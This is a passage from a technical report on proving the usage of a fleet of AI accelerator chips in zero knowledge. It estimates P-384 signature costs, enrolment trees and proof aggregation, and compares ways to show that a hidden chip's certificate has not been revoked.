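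In 2024, Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat published a faster method as part of a credential scheme for phones. Their proof system works in P-256's own field, so it needs no companion curve, and they reported proving one signature in about 60 milliseconds. All three designs are fast because they fit their mathematics to P-256. The same method for finding companion curves should work for P-384, but a designer would have to build a new circuit.

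Projects that prove hardware attestations have mostly used zkVMs instead. *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation* describes running Intel's whole verification procedure in RISC Zero's zkVM, including the checks on the certificate chain, the signature for the quoting enclave and the signature on the report. The project reused existing software after patching one cryptographic library. A proof took eight hours on a 64-core server without a GPU. The project then converted it into a much smaller proof of a different type that a blockchain could check cheaply.

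Anastasia proves each certificate separately and joins the proofs, because a single proof for the whole chain ran out of memory on a phone. Proving a two-level chain with P-256 signatures takes about 30 seconds on a Google Pixel 9a. Android's real chains also contain a P-384 signature, which the prototype does not yet support.

Automata, which sells software for proving attestations, lists Intel, AMD and AWS hardware. It also says its products protect systems with Nvidia H100s, but this may not mean that they include a proof over the GPU's own certificates. A GPU version would combine existing parts of these systems. However, it would have to use the P-384 curve throughout.

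### What P-384 costs

Bak measured the same program with both curves. It took 11.8 million cycles with P-256 and 47.8 million with P-384. Each run checked three signatures: the authority's signature on the certificate, the holder's signature on a challenge, and another signature by the holder from which the system derives a tag against double registration. That averages about 3.9 million cycles per P-256 signature and 16 million per P-384 signature, including parsing and hashing.

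Most of the difference comes from the length of the numbers. A 384-bit number has 1.5 times as many words as a 256-bit number, so multiplying two of them takes 2.25 times as many word products. The multipliers are also 1.5 times as long, so they require 1.5 times as many doublings. Together these give a factor of about 3.4, while the measured factor is 4.05. Differences between the two software libraries may account for the rest.

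Bak ran ordinary Rust code for both curves, and precompiles could reduce the computation considerably. Succinct, which makes SP1, the zkVM Bak used, reports that precompiles for one curve cut the computation needed to check a certain type of proof from 187.2 million cycles to 8.1 million. For another curve, it reports a drop from 6 billion cycles to 50 million for 512 signatures. These are the vendor's own figures, for curves that blockchains use heavily. Support for the curves in hardware certificates came later. In early 2025, Succinct's *Patched Crates* offered a precompile that recovered P-256 keys from signatures but did not yet speed up ordinary verification.

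RISC Zero (2025) offers precompiles for arithmetic on large numbers and lets developers define their own, which could make P-384 faster. If a P-384 precompile gave a twentyfold reduction in cycles, similar to Succinct's first result, a signature would take 0.8 million cycles. The real reduction in work would be smaller, because the prover also has to prove the precompile's own equations.

### The cost for 20,000 chips

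The circuit compares the key in an H100's root certificate with the accepted root key, so it doesn't need to check that certificate's signature. That leaves four certificate signatures to check for each chip, plus the signature on the usage record. Each of these five checks takes 16 million cycles, so a chip takes 80 million cycles and the fleet takes 1.6 × 10^12.

The program can check the shared model and provisioner certificates once, put their keys in a small table, and look up the right key whenever a device identity certificate refers to it. That leaves three signatures to check per chip, plus a handful for the shared certificates.

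The owner can reduce the proving work further by enrolling the chips. The owner proves each chip's device identity and attestation certificates once, and the program enters the keys in a Merkle tree. In later quarters, the circuit checks the signature on the usage record, then a path of 15 hashes to show that the signing key is in the tree. Bak puts a Merkle check at about 40,000 cycles. Even ten times that would be only 2.5% of the cycles needed to check a P-384 signature.

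| Method | Signatures per quarter | Cycles per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain for every chip | 100,000 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| Shared certificates checked once | about 60,000 | 9.6 × 10^11 |
| Enrolled chips | 20,000 | 3.2 × 10^11 |

Enrolment takes 40,000 signature checks, or 6.4 × 10^11 cycles, so it saves nothing in the first quarter. Over a year, the owner would need 6.4 × 10^12 cycles with the first method, 3.8 × 10^12 with the second and 1.9 × 10^12 with enrolment. A firmware update changes the attestation key and adds one signature check per chip. An owner that updated every quarter would need twice as many cycles for enrolled chips as the table shows.

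Bak's P-256 run took about five minutes on an Apple M1 laptop processor. If proving time is proportional to cycle count, the same machine would need 94 days for the enrolled fleet, slightly longer than the quarter, and about 470 days for the full chains. However, the work can easily be split across the owner's 20,000 accelerators. Bak estimates that the P-256 run would take one to two minutes on a GPU. At that rate, each accelerator could prove its own full chain and usage record in 7 to 14 minutes, about 0.01% of the quarter. The GPU time has not been measured, but even if it were ten times longer than estimated, proving would take only about 0.1% of the quarter.

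Market prices support this. Espresso, which provides services to blockchains, buys proofs that attestations from AWS's Nitro enclaves (isolated areas of a server for confidential work) are valid, according to its *ZK Attestation Verification*. The work is similar to checking an H100 chain because, as Marlin's *On-chain verification of AWS Nitro Enclave attestations* explains, every certificate in the bundle and the signature on the attestation use P-384 with SHA-384. Espresso estimated the price at $0.13 per proof in January 2026, when it paid in a cryptocurrency. At that price, 20,000 full-chain proofs a quarter would cost $2,600.

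Espresso sends its attestations to an outside network of provers. Whoever generates a proof sees the private inputs, so a chip owner that did the same would reveal every serial number and count to the network. The owner therefore has to run the prover on its own machines.

Given these figures, the owner could manage without enrolment. Its main benefit may be simplicity, since the program that runs every quarter would no longer have to read certificates. Nvidia has already fixed the curve for its certificates, but nobody has yet built the usage counter, so its designers can still choose the curve for signing usage records. If they chose P-256 and gave each chip a certified P-256 key, the quarterly computation for enrolled chips would fall to about 8 × 10^10 cycles.

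### Combining the proofs

A single proof over 20,000 chips would be awkward to generate, because one machine would have to handle the whole run and an error near the end could waste everything done before it. Proof aggregation lets the owner divide the work into smaller proofs and combine them. Checking a proof is a computation, so the owner can run a program in a zkVM that checks the smaller proofs, then prove that the program ran correctly. This final proof covers everything the smaller proofs showed.

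For example, the owner could make 200 proofs of 100 chips each. For enrolled chips, each batch takes 1.6 × 10^9 cycles. By Succinct's figure, checking one proof takes 8.1 million cycles, so checking all 200 adds 1.6 × 10^9, the same as one more batch. If the owner proved each chip separately, checking the 20,000 proofs would add 1.6 × 10^11 cycles, about half as many as the signatures take.

The combining program checks that each batch proof is valid and that all the batches used the same period, list of enrolled keys and revocation list. It adds the subtotals and compares the sum with the limit L. It also checks that no chip appears in two batches, as condition 4 of the full statement requires. If each batch lists its chips in enrolment-tree order and outputs the first and last positions, the combining program only needs to check that these ranges do not overlap.

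The subtotals and places would be revealing if anyone else saw them, but the owner can keep the batch proofs and send only the final one to the verifier. Only the final proof therefore has to be zero-knowledge. A designer shouldn't assume it is, because a proof system can produce short proofs without hiding the inputs.

Blockchain projects usually convert the result into a very small proof at the end, because every operation on a blockchain costs money. Groth16, the most common format for this, needs a secret setup for each circuit, as Cinderella did. A regulator with an ordinary computer could accept a larger proof from a system that needs no such setup.

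### Who keeps the enrolment list?

Once later proofs rely on the enrolment tree instead of the certificates, whoever controls the tree decides which keys count as belonging to real chips. Adding a false key lets the owner sign records for a chip that doesn't exist, and deleting a real one makes an honest owner's proof fail.

The owner could maintain the list itself if the verifier required a proof for every change. The owner would publish the top of the tree with a proof that each entry passed the full chain check. To add chips later, it would prove that the new tree contains every old entry plus some new ones that passed. The verifier would store the latest value and reject proofs that used any other. Nobody would have to trust the owner, because the verifier would rely on Nvidia's keys and the proof system, as it does without enrolment. The owner could keep the entries secret. If it published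 them, they would have to be commitments, because Nvidia could recognise plain hashes of the keys it has certified.

Alternatively, the regulator could enrol chips when they arrive at a data centre. It would check the chains with ordinary software, so no circuit would need to read a certificate. The regulator would learn which chips the owner has, but the quarterly proofs would still hide how much each one did. Under a treaty, other states would have to trust that regulator not to enrol nonexistent chips for a company in its own country. They could require inspectors from several states to sign each version of the list of enrolled chips.

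Nvidia could also publish a tree of every device identity key it has certified. With three million chips, the path from a key to the root would have 22 hashes, and the owner's chips would be hidden among everyone else's. This would require no more trust in Nvidia than the certificates do, since Nvidia can already certify keys that belong to no chip. The tree might make such keys easier to detect if outsiders could compare the number of entries with the number of chips sold. But it would not cover the attestation keys, so the owner would still have to prove one certificate signature for each chip, or enrol those keys separately.

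Putting the list on a blockchain would make changes to it public, but someone would still have to decide which changes to allow. In Bak's system, an administrator can add certificate authorities, replace the top of the tree by hand and halt all registrations.

Enrolment also goes out of date. Bak's registrations lapse on the day the underlying certificate expires, because the program reads the expiry date when it checks the chain. But the program cannot check in advance whether the manufacturer will revoke the certificate. If a chip is enrolled in January and somebody extracts its key in March, the chip stays in the tree, so the quarterly proof also has to check every enrolled chip against the current revocation list.

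## How can a hidden key be shown to be unrevoked?

A Merkle path shows that a key is on a list, but showing that a key is absent is harder because there is no entry to point to. Either the circuit reads the entire revocation list, or the publisher arranges the list so that a short proof can show a gap where the key would be.

Most known methods come from work on digital identity documents, where a person wants to show a website that a digital driving licence is still valid without revealing its number. Chip owners have the same problem with thousands of certificates at a time.

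The cost estimates here assume a deliberately long list of one million revoked certificates. *zkRevoke*, by Manimaran, Raikwar and colleagues, cites a 1% revocation rate for web certificates. At that rate, a manufacturer with three million chips would have a list of 30,000.

### Reading the whole list

The most direct method is in Bak's program, which takes a complete revocation list as a private input and handles it in five steps:

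1. It parses the list.
2. It checks that the list and the hidden certificate have the same issuer.
3. It checks that the proof's timestamp falls between the list's issue date and the date of the next update.
4. It checks the signature on the list with the issuer's public key.
5. It checks that the hidden certificate's serial number is not among the entries.

This requires trusting only the issuer. The owner supplies the list but cannot delete an entry without invalidating the signature. It can, however, choose an older list that has not expired.

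Checking a one-entry revocation list of less than a kilobyte increased the RSA version of the program from 17.4 million cycles to 23.2 million. One RSA signature check takes about 5.7 million cycles, so it accounts for nearly all of the added 5.8 million. Checking one of Nvidia's P-384 signatures would take about 16 million cycles.

Reading a long revocation list takes more work than checking its signature. Going by Bak's figures, parsing and hashing the short list takes something like 80,000 cycles, or very roughly 100 cycles per byte. An entry with a 64-bit serial number, a date and a reason takes about 40 bytes, so a list of a million entries would be 40 megabytes. Reading it would take about 4 × 10^9 cycles, the same as about 250 signature checks.

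The program has to read the list only once per run, however many chips it looks up. In a single run for the whole fleet, reading would add about 1% to the 3.2 × 10^11 cycles that 20,000 enrolled chips need for their usage signatures. But if the owner divided the fleet into 200 batches, the program would read the list 200 times, which takes 8 × 10^11 cycles. To avoid reading the whole list in every batch, the program needs a short value that stands for it.

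### Neighbours in a sorted tree

The root of a Merkle tree is such a value, and sorting the entries first makes it possible to prove that a serial number is absent. Suppose the revoked serial numbers are 17, 42, 90 and 131. The publisher adds 0 at the start and a number M, larger than any possible serial number, at the end, then builds a Merkle tree over the result.

To show that chip 55 is not revoked, the owner proves that 42 and 90 are both in the tree, that they occupy neighbouring positions, and that 42 < 55 < 90. Nothing can lie between two neighbours in a sorted list, so 55 is not in the tree. These numbers stay hidden, and the verifier sees only the root. The two added entries, called sentinels, give every serial number a neighbour on each side. Chip 8, for example, lies between 0 and 17.

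The circuit has to check the positions of the two entries as well as their values. Otherwise the owner of revoked chip 42 could present 17 and 90, which are both in the tree and lie on either side of 42. The circuit should calculate each position from the left and right turns on the path to the root instead of accepting a number from the owner. Bak's program also has inputs for this method: two neighbouring entries, a path for each, the turns along each path and the two positions.

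The circuit compares numbers in a finite field with the same method used for the cap on usage counts. It computes 55 − 42 − 1 = 12 and 90 − 55 − 1 = 34, and checks that both are small and non-negative. For the revoked chip 42, the first result would be −1, which wraps around to a huge number and fails the check.

A tree with a million entries has 20 levels, so two paths take 40 hashes. The publisher can halve the number of hashes by putting both ends of a gap in the same leaf, such as (42, 90). The proof then needs only one path, and the circuit no longer has to compare positions.

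*imt-tree*, a software library for private voting by holders of the cryptocurrency Zcash, puts three consecutive entries in each leaf. To show that 55 is not on the list, the owner uses the leaf (42, 90, 131) and proves that 42 < 55 < 131 and that 55 is not 90. The owner proves the second part by supplying a number w with (55 − 90) × w = 1, which exists unless the difference is zero. The library's tree has 29 levels and room for 256 million entries, and each check takes 31 hashes. It was designed for a list of tags that mark spent coins. That list had about 51 million entries in February 2026, according to an earlier version of *imt-tree*, and a chip manufacturer's list would be far shorter.

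The amount of work depends on the hash function. Bak's figure for a Merkle check is 40,000 cycles. If that covers four levels, as it would for 16 certificate authorities, each hash takes 10,000 cycles. Hashing one leaf and 20 levels would then take about 0.2 million cycles, just over 1% of a P-384 signature check, and the whole fleet would need about 4 × 10^9 cycles.

In a handwritten circuit, designers can use Poseidon, a hash function made for finite-field arithmetic. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (Babel and Sedlmeir, 2023) counts 240 multiplication equations per Poseidon hash and 5 more per level to put the two inputs in order. At that rate, the lookup takes about 5,100 equations, compared with 4,218 for a signature scheme designed for circuits. The lookup is therefore a small part of the proof for chips mainly because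 P-384 signatures take so many equations to check.

### Other trees

A sparse Merkle tree gives every possible entry a fixed place. *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees* (Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters, 2016) describes one with a leaf for every possible output of a hash function. A 256-bit hash gives 2^256 leaves, but nearly all are empty. Empty branches of the same height have the same hash, so a computer needs to store only the occupied parts. To show that a chip is not revoked, the owner hashes its serial number to find its leaf and proves that the leaf is empty.

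These proofs take under 4 milliseconds outside a circuit, but inside one the number of levels is a problem. Aztec's *Indexed Merkle Tree* counts 254 hashes per proof for a tree over a 254-bit field, and *Efficient (Non-)Membership Tree from Multicollision-Resistance with Applications to Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) calls trees of up to 256 levels inefficient for zero-knowledge proofs. At 10,000 cycles per hash, 256 levels would take 2.6 million cycles per chip, which is 12 times as many as the sorted tree needs but only 16% of what a P-384 signature check needs.

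Non-membership proofs take less computation with a shallower sparse tree. *Merkle Tree-Based Revocation Mechanisms for Verifiable Credentials* reports 250 to 350 milliseconds per proof on a laptop for trees of up to 32 levels. But if a million entries fall at random into the 2^32 places of a 32-level tree, about 116 pairs will share a place. With 64 levels, any shared place would be very unlikely.

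Aztec prefers an indexed tree, in which each leaf holds a value, the next higher value and the position of that next value. The leaf for 42 points to 90, so one path to that leaf proves that no value between them is in the tree. If the issuer then revokes 60, the publisher changes the leaf for 42 to point to 60 and adds a leaf at the end that points from 60 to 90. In a sorted tree, every entry after 42 would shift by one place. Those shifts matter on a blockchain, where each change costs money, but a manufacturer that updates its list once a day could rebuild a sorted tree of a million entries with about two million hashes, which takes a laptop a few seconds.

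Another option is a status list with one bit per certificate, 0 for valid and 1 for revoked. *An Analysis of Revocation Schemes for Verifiable Credentials* (Plasencia and Watanabe) puts the size at 125 kilobytes for a million certificates before compression. The verifier normally sees the bit's position, which identifies the certificate, but a zero-knowledge circuit could hide the position. If the list is stored in a tree with 256 bits per leaf, three million chips need only 14 levels, regardless of how many are revoked. But every chip needs a certified position on the list, and Nvidia's 64-bit serial numbers are too large to serve as positions.

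PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, has been looking for a suitable tree for digital identity documents. Plasencia's *Revocation in zkID* (2026) examined approaches based on Merkle trees. Plasencia's *LeanIMT+* (2026) presents a tree that supports both membership and non-membership proofs, and *Privacy-Preserving Revocation for Verifiable Credentials Using Zero-Knowledge Non-Membership Proofs* (2026) appeared on the same day. *Non-membership tree*, a project page, describes using a sorted tree for revocation in an identity system called OpenAC. It labels the scheme a research preview that the project has not implemented, and lists the hash function, the update schedule and the key that signs the root as undecided.

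The chip owner also needs a way to get a path without disclosing which serial number it is for. The Zcash library uses private information retrieval, a technique for fetching an item from a server without revealing to the server which item was fetched. A chip owner can more easily download the entire 40-megabyte list and compute the paths itself.

### A list of valid keys

If Nvidia published a tree of all the device identity keys it has certified, it could revoke keys by deleting them from the tree. One path of 22 hashes would then show that Nvidia certified a key and has not revoked it. This would take about as much work as a proof that uses the sorted tree of revoked certificates.

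*Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* (Rosenberg, 2024) describes zk-creds, a credential system of this kind in which issuers add credentials to a public list instead of signing them. Proving one's age anonymously with a passport took less than 150 milliseconds.

*Merkle Tree-Based Revocation Mechanisms for Verifiable Credentials* finds that membership proofs are faster, but recommends a tree of revoked credentials because it changes only after a revocation, whereas a tree of valid credentials changes whenever the issuer creates one. This matters for a government that issues licences every minute, but less for a chip owner that needs one up-to-date tree per quarter.

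If a publisher forgets to add a key to the valid list, an honest owner's proof fails and the owner complains. But if it forgets to delete a compromised key from the valid list, or to add one to the revoked list, the compromised chip passes and probably nobody notices. A list of valid keys also shows how many chips the manufacturer has made, unless the list includes dummy entries.

A signed status reply works like a list of valid keys with only one entry. Cinderella uses OCSP replies this way, so its circuit checks a signature, a date and the word "good", however long the revocation list is. Bak estimates that checking the reply would add 3.9 million cycles with P-256. With P-384 it would add 16 million per chip, which would double the quarterly signature work for enrolled chips. If the service signs replies with its own key, the circuit would also have to check that key's certificate once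 for the whole fleet.

### RSA accumulators

An accumulator represents a list by one algebraic value instead of a tree, so the proof doesn't grow with the list. The RSA version works with whole numbers that wrap around at N, the product of two large secret primes. The publisher assigns each revoked certificate its own prime, multiplies these primes to get u, and publishes c = g^u, where g is a fixed number.

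Let x be the prime for a chip that is not revoked. Then x does not divide u, so the two numbers have no common factor. Euclid's algorithm finds whole numbers a and b, one of them negative, such that

a·u + b·x = 1.

The owner computes d = g^(−b), and the check is whether

c^a = d^x · g.

This holds because c^a = g^(a·u) = g^(1 − b·x) = (g^(−b))^x · g.

For example, if the revoked primes are 3, 5 and 7, then u = 105. For a chip with x = 11, the values a = 2 and b = −19 work, since 210 − 209 = 1. The owner computes d = g^19. The left side of the check is (g^105)^2 = g^210, and the right side is (g^19)^11 · g = g^210.

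An owner whose chip has the revoked prime 7 cannot find a and b, because a·105 + b·7 is always a multiple of 7 and never equals 1. Finding some other d that passes the check would give the owner a seventh root of g. Since c is the seventh power of g^15, c^a = d^7 · g would mean that (g^(15a)/d)^7 = g. Cryptographers assume that finding such a root is infeasible for anyone who does not know the two primes whose product is N.

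Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can easily compute the root and make any revoked key pass as unrevoked. The verifier therefore has to trust whoever generated N to have deleted the factors. Rival states could generate N together so that no single state learned them, but this is the same kind of joint setup that makes Cinderella awkward for a treaty.

Each revocation changes c, so the owner must update a and d. Suppose the publisher revokes the prime 13, which makes u equal to 1,365. The owner finds whole numbers a′ and r such that 13·a′ = a + r·x. These are a′ = 1 and r = 1, because 13 = 2 + 11. The owner then multiplies d by c^r, using the old c, and gets g^19 · g^105 = g^124. The check still holds because (g^124)^11 · g = g^1365.

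Calculating d for the first time is slow. With 256-bit primes, a million revocations make u 256 million bits long, and computing d takes about 256 million squarings. At a microsecond each, that is four minutes per chip, or 59 days of processor time for the fleet. The work can be split across many processors, and later updates are quick.

For 2048-bit numbers, Plasencia and Watanabe give indicative timings of 11.5 milliseconds to generate a non-membership proof of about 512 bytes and 14.3 milliseconds to verify it. At that speed, a verifier would need about five minutes to check 20,000 separate proofs, not counting any extra work to hide x.

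Moving the accumulator check into the circuit would hide x but take much more computation. An RSA signature check usually needs 17 multiplications of 2048-bit numbers, so Bak's figure of 5.7 million cycles per check works out to about 340,000 cycles per multiplication. With 256-bit primes, the accumulator check needs roughly 450 multiplications, or 1.5 × 10^8 cycles per chip, which is over nine times as many as a P-384 signature check takes.

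The circuit also has to connect the certificate to its prime. Serial numbers cannot be used directly because most are not prime. With u = 105, a valid certificate numbered 15 would fail because 15 shares the factors 3 and 5 with u. The manufacturer could avoid this by writing a prime into every certificate, but existing certificates don't have one.

Accumulators based on pairings treat the list of revoked numbers as a polynomial and don't need primes. For the numbers 3, 5 and 7, the polynomial is f(z) = (z + 3)(z + 5)(z + 7). Dividing f(z) by z + x leaves the remainder f(−x), which is zero exactly when x is on the list. For x = 5 the remainder is 0, and for x = 11 it is (−8)(−6)(−4) = −192.

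The publisher picks a secret number s and publishes the elliptic-curve point f(s)·P, where P is a fixed point. The owner's proof contains the remainder and a point made from the quotient. The verifier checks that the division is correct using a pairing, a function that can check one multiplication between numbers hidden in curve points. Anyone who knows s can make a revoked key pass, so this version requires trusting the publisher or a joint setup.

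Plasencia and Watanabe compare two pairing-based designs. In one, the accumulator changes whenever the publisher adds an entry, and owners update their proofs with a polynomial the publisher sends out. In the other, the accumulator stays the same when entries are added, but only if nobody needs non-membership proofs, so it would suit a list of valid keys.

Accumulators can also require large files. Babel and Sedlmeir report that the identity system Hyperledger AnonCreds needs 2.6 megabytes of data for a registry of 10,000 credentials, and they estimate over a gigabyte for a registry of millions. That much data would be a problem for a phone but not for a data centre. For chips, the main obstacle is the arithmetic inside the circuit.

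### Intel's anonymous signatures

Intel chose a different method for SGX, its technology for running programs in protected memory. The method, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), is a group signature scheme in which a chip signs as a member of a large group. The verifier learns that a genuine Intel chip signed but not which one.

Each signature includes a curve point B and the point K = f·B, where f is the chip's secret key. To revoke a chip, Intel publishes the pair (B, K) from one of its signatures. Every chip that signs must then prove, for each listed pair, that K is not its own f times B.

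To prove this for one pair, the signer picks a random number r and publishes T = r·(f·B − K). It also proves in zero knowledge that it calculated T correctly, with the same f as in its new signature. The verifier checks that T is not the zero point of the curve. For a revoked chip, f·B − K is zero, so T is zero whatever r is. For any other chip, T looks random and reveals nothing about f.

Intel can revoke a chip from a single bad signature without knowing which chip made it. This could be useful if a forged usage record appeared and nobody knew whose key had signed it.

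However, the work grows in proportion to the list's length. Rosenberg notes that this has caused significant efficiency problems for revocation in Intel's scheme. With a million listed signatures, 20,000 chips would have to generate 2 × 10^10 inequality proofs. Each proof takes more than 100 bytes, so the verifier would receive over two terabytes. Rosenberg's SNARKBlock, a scheme for proving that a user is not on a website's blocklist, reduces the repeated work. The user makes a separate proof for each part of the list, keeps the proofs and reuses them later in a form that nobody can link to earlier uses. Verification time grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

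Manimaran and colleagues avoid the long proof by publishing tags. The issuer gives each credential a secret seed, and in each period the holder shows the tag H(seed, period) with a proof that the issuer signed the seed. The issuer publishes the tags of all revoked credentials for that period, and the verifier checks outside the circuit whether the holder's tag is among them. This would take one hash per chip, and an owner who entered the same chip twice would produce the same tag twice. But the manufacturer knows every seed, so it could recognise every chip in the owner's proof if it saw the tags. Nvidia's certificates also contain no such seed.

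### Which certificates to check

Serial numbers are unique only within one issuer, so provisioners A and B may each have a chip 42. If A has revoked its chip 42, the owner could supply B's revocation list, which has a valid signature and does not contain 42. The issuer comparison in Bak's second step prevents this.

With a tree, the publisher should combine the issuer and serial number in each entry, such as A-42. The sorted tree Bak describes holds only serial numbers, so if a registry accepts several authorities, a revocation by one would also block people whose unrevoked certificates from another have the same number.

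Putting all issuers in one tree also protects privacy. Babel and Sedlmeir consider 50 million people who each hold three kinds of credential, with each revocation registry covering 100,000 credentials. Each kind then has 500 registries, which gives 125 million possible combinations, so the three registries a person refers to almost identify them. Similarly, if a chip owner's proof named a separate list for each provisioner, the verifier would learn which provisioners had certified the fleet.

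The circuit must also check the certificates above the chip's own for revocation. Bak's program looks up only the user's certificate. For an H100, this would mean checking the device identity certificate and ignoring the provisioner and model certificates. If somebody stole a provisioning key, Nvidia would revoke the provisioner's certificate, but a circuit that didn't check it would still accept every fake chip the thief certified. The extra lookups add little work because chips share these certificates. The fleet would need 20,000 lookups for device identities and a handful for the rest.

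The chip issues its own attestation certificate but does not publish a revocation list. Revoking the device identity certificate also invalidates the attestation certificate below it. To withdraw one attestation key while keeping the chip in use, the publisher could add an entry with that key's hash, which would require another 20,000 lookups.

Enrolment makes it easier to forget these checks, because the quarterly circuit no longer processes the certificates' serial numbers. Each entry in the enrolment tree should therefore contain the signing key, the issuer and serial number of the device identity certificate, and identifiers for the certificates above it.

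### Who builds the tree?

An issuer signs its revocation list, but that signature doesn't cover a tree built from the list. If the builder leaves out revoked chip 42, then 17 and 90 become neighbours and the owner of chip 42 can produce a valid proof that it isn't revoked. The proof wouldn't reveal the omission, because the verifier sees only the tree's root.

The issuer could also sign the root, as *Non-membership tree* proposes. In Bak's system, an administrator sets the root, so users have to trust the administrator to copy the list correctly.

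Revocation lists are public, so a regulator can download the signed lists, check the signatures, sort the entries and build the tree with ordinary software, without trusting anyone else to build it. The owner does the same, and both get the same root. The regulator then uses its own root as a public input and rejects any proof made with a different one, which also stops the owner from choosing an old list.

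Processing the 40 megabytes on a blockchain would be very expensive, so somebody could instead run a zkVM program that reads the signed list, builds the tree and outputs the root with a proof that it matches the list. At the rates assumed above, reading takes 4 × 10^9 cycles and the two million hashes take 2 × 10^10, which together is about 8% of the fleet's quarterly signature work. One proof would serve every owner, and it would not have to be zero-knowledge because its inputs are public.

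### Skipped checks

In Bak's program, the revocation list is a private input, and the program skips the check if that input is empty. The public outputs include nothing about the list, so someone with a revoked certificate could supply an empty input and get a valid proof with the same kind of public outputs as a proof that checked a real list. Bak writes that the proof shows a check against a valid signed list, but that would be true only if the program rejected an empty input.

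The sorted tree in the same system doesn't have this weakness when the administrator turns it on. The proof publicly outputs the tree's root, or zero if the check is disabled, and the blockchain program compares that output with the stored root. A proof that skipped the lookup would output zero and be rejected. But if the administrator leaves the stored root at zero, users have neither safeguard. Only the tree method reliably catches a dishonest holder, and it depends on trusting the administrator who builds the tree.

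A circuit for chips should have no option to skip the revocation check. If a manufacturer has not revoked anything, the tree contains only the sentinels 0 and M. Chip 55 lies between them, so the circuit runs the same check as it would for a full list.

Unused places in a batch create a similar risk. A circuit built for 100 chips has to fill the empty places with dummy records when a batch contains only 37. If dummies could skip the revocation check, an owner might label a revoked chip as a dummy. The Zcash library requires dummies to pass the non-membership check too. For chips, the circuit should also ensure that a dummy has a count of zero and does not add to the number of records.

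### Comparison for 20,000 chips

The table shows the extra work per quarter when a million certificates are revoked. It assumes 10,000 cycles per hash and one lookup per chip. The percentages are relative to the 3.2 × 10^11 cycles needed to check the enrolled fleet's usage signatures.

| Method | Trust needed beyond the issuer's signature | Extra cycles | Share of signature work |
|---|---|---|---|
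| Whole list, read once | None | 4 × 10^9 | 1% |
| Whole list, read in each of 200 batches | None | 8 × 10^11 | 250% |
| Sorted tree with one gap per leaf | None if the verifier builds the tree | 4 × 10^9 | 1% |
| Sparse tree with 256 levels | None if the verifier builds the tree | 5 × 10^10 | 16% |
| Tree of three million valid keys | Manufacturer keeps the list complete | 5 × 10^9 | 1% |
| Signed status replies | Status service, which learns the serial numbers | 3.2 × 10^11 | 100% |
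| RSA accumulator checked in-circuit | Whoever generated N | 3 × 10^12 | 940% |
| Published tags | Manufacturer, which can recognise every chip | 2 × 10^8 | Under 0.1% |
| EPID | Issuer of the group keys | 2 × 10^10 inequality proofs, made outside a circuit | Not comparable |

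## Who revokes a chip's key, and how soon does a proof reflect it?

A proof can reflect a revocation only after someone publishes the revocation in a form the circuit can read. The most efficient methods for a hidden fleet need a complete list of revoked certificates, and Nvidia does not appear to publish one.

### What the manufacturers publish today

Nvidia opened its certificate status service (OCSP) in July 2023. According to Nvidia's *Releases*, the first version covered the H100's device certificates and the certificates behind Nvidia's reference values for drivers and firmware. A year later, Nvidia added certificates for NVSwitch, the chip that connects GPUs to each other. Nvidia's device identity site has sections for certificate policies and issue reporting, and an older version had a "Report Compromise" page, but the site still shows no revocation list.

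An issuer's certificate policy normally covers who may request a revocation, what evidence the issuer requires and how quickly it must act. Nvidia's documentation for the status service sets no deadline for revoking a key after it is reported stolen. If Nvidia's certificate policy sets none either, a regulator or treaty body would have to negotiate one, because it could not otherwise tell how out of date a "good" status might be.

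As far as published sources show, Nvidia has never announced that it revoked a particular GPU's certificate. Outsiders can't check whether it has revoked any, because the status service only returns the status of serial numbers the requester already has. Nvidia may never have found a compromised chip, or it may have revoked hundreds of certificates without telling anyone.

Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* gives more evidence that Nvidia withdraws firmware. It has a column for the status of the reference files and refers to a status called CERTHOLD. In X.509, a "certificate hold" is a revocation that the issuer can later undo. Nvidia's verification software reports the reason for a revocation and adds a warning if the reason is a hold.

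Nvidia's device certificates also seem never to expire. Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service verifies Nvidia GPUs for customers, publishes a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. In it, the certificates for the driver and firmware values expire in late 2027, while the device chain expires on 31 December 9999. Nvidia can therefore withdraw a device certificate only by revoking it. Most issuers remove a revoked certificate from their revocation list after its expiry date, but a list of revoked Nvidia device certificates could only grow.

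Intel and AMD publish revocation lists that anyone can download. Intel's lists cover its processors' certificates, and Intel also publishes a signed file that rates each patch level, from up to date to revoked. AMD publishes one list per product family, which appears to cover the family's signing key and not individual chips, since AMD's root key signs the list. Downloading a list shows an interest in a whole family of processors, but not in any particular one. A verifier could build a sorted tree from either company's lists.

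Checking Nvidia GPUs through another company still relies on information from Nvidia. Intel's customers can run Nvidia's verifier locally, but the verifier fetches the certificate status and reference values from Nvidia's servers.

### Why a status query fits badly with a hidden key

A status query contains the chip's serial number, so Nvidia can see which chip someone is checking. In 2025, Nvidia announced that from 15 August it would require an API key, which users get by creating an Nvidia account, and would slow down requests without one. Nvidia could then link a serial number to a customer account as well as to a network address. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores status replies on the customer's premises. This would hide from Nvidia when a customer checks a chip, but customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use the product, and the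 replies still come from Nvidia.

If the owner used signed replies as hidden inputs instead of a list, four details would need care.

The first problem is that the owner could use an old reply. In an ordinary check a nonce prevents this, but here the owner sends the queries and would pick the nonce. If Nvidia revoked a chip on 10 April, the owner could use a "good" reply saved on 9 April. The circuit would have to require replies from a date that the verifier sets. If replies are valid for only a day, the owner would need to send 20,000 queries in that day, or one about every four seconds.

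Second, the circuit must accept only the status "good". The service can also return "unknown", so a circuit that rejected only "revoked" might accept certificates that Nvidia never issued.

Third, the key that signs the replies has to be online all day. The sample reply comes with a certificate for that key, valid from October 2023 to October 2026. The certificate has a flag telling software not to check whether Nvidia has revoked it, so anyone who stole the key could sign "good" for any revoked chip until the certificate expired. A key that signs a daily or quarterly list could stay offline between signings.

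Last, the service may not scale. *RFC 9919*, a standard for using the protocol at high volume, notes that ordinary deployments suit small and medium-sized certificate systems but run into limits of efficiency and cost in larger ones. Still, 20,000 queries a quarter is a small load, so confidentiality is a much stronger reason than scale to use a list.

### A dated list, a public log and a deadline

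To replace the query, the manufacturer could sign a complete list of revoked keys on a fixed schedule and give each edition a date and a number. Each entry would need the issuer, serial number, revocation date and reason. X.509 lists can also include an "invalidity date", the day the issuer believes the key was compromised, which may be months before the revocation.

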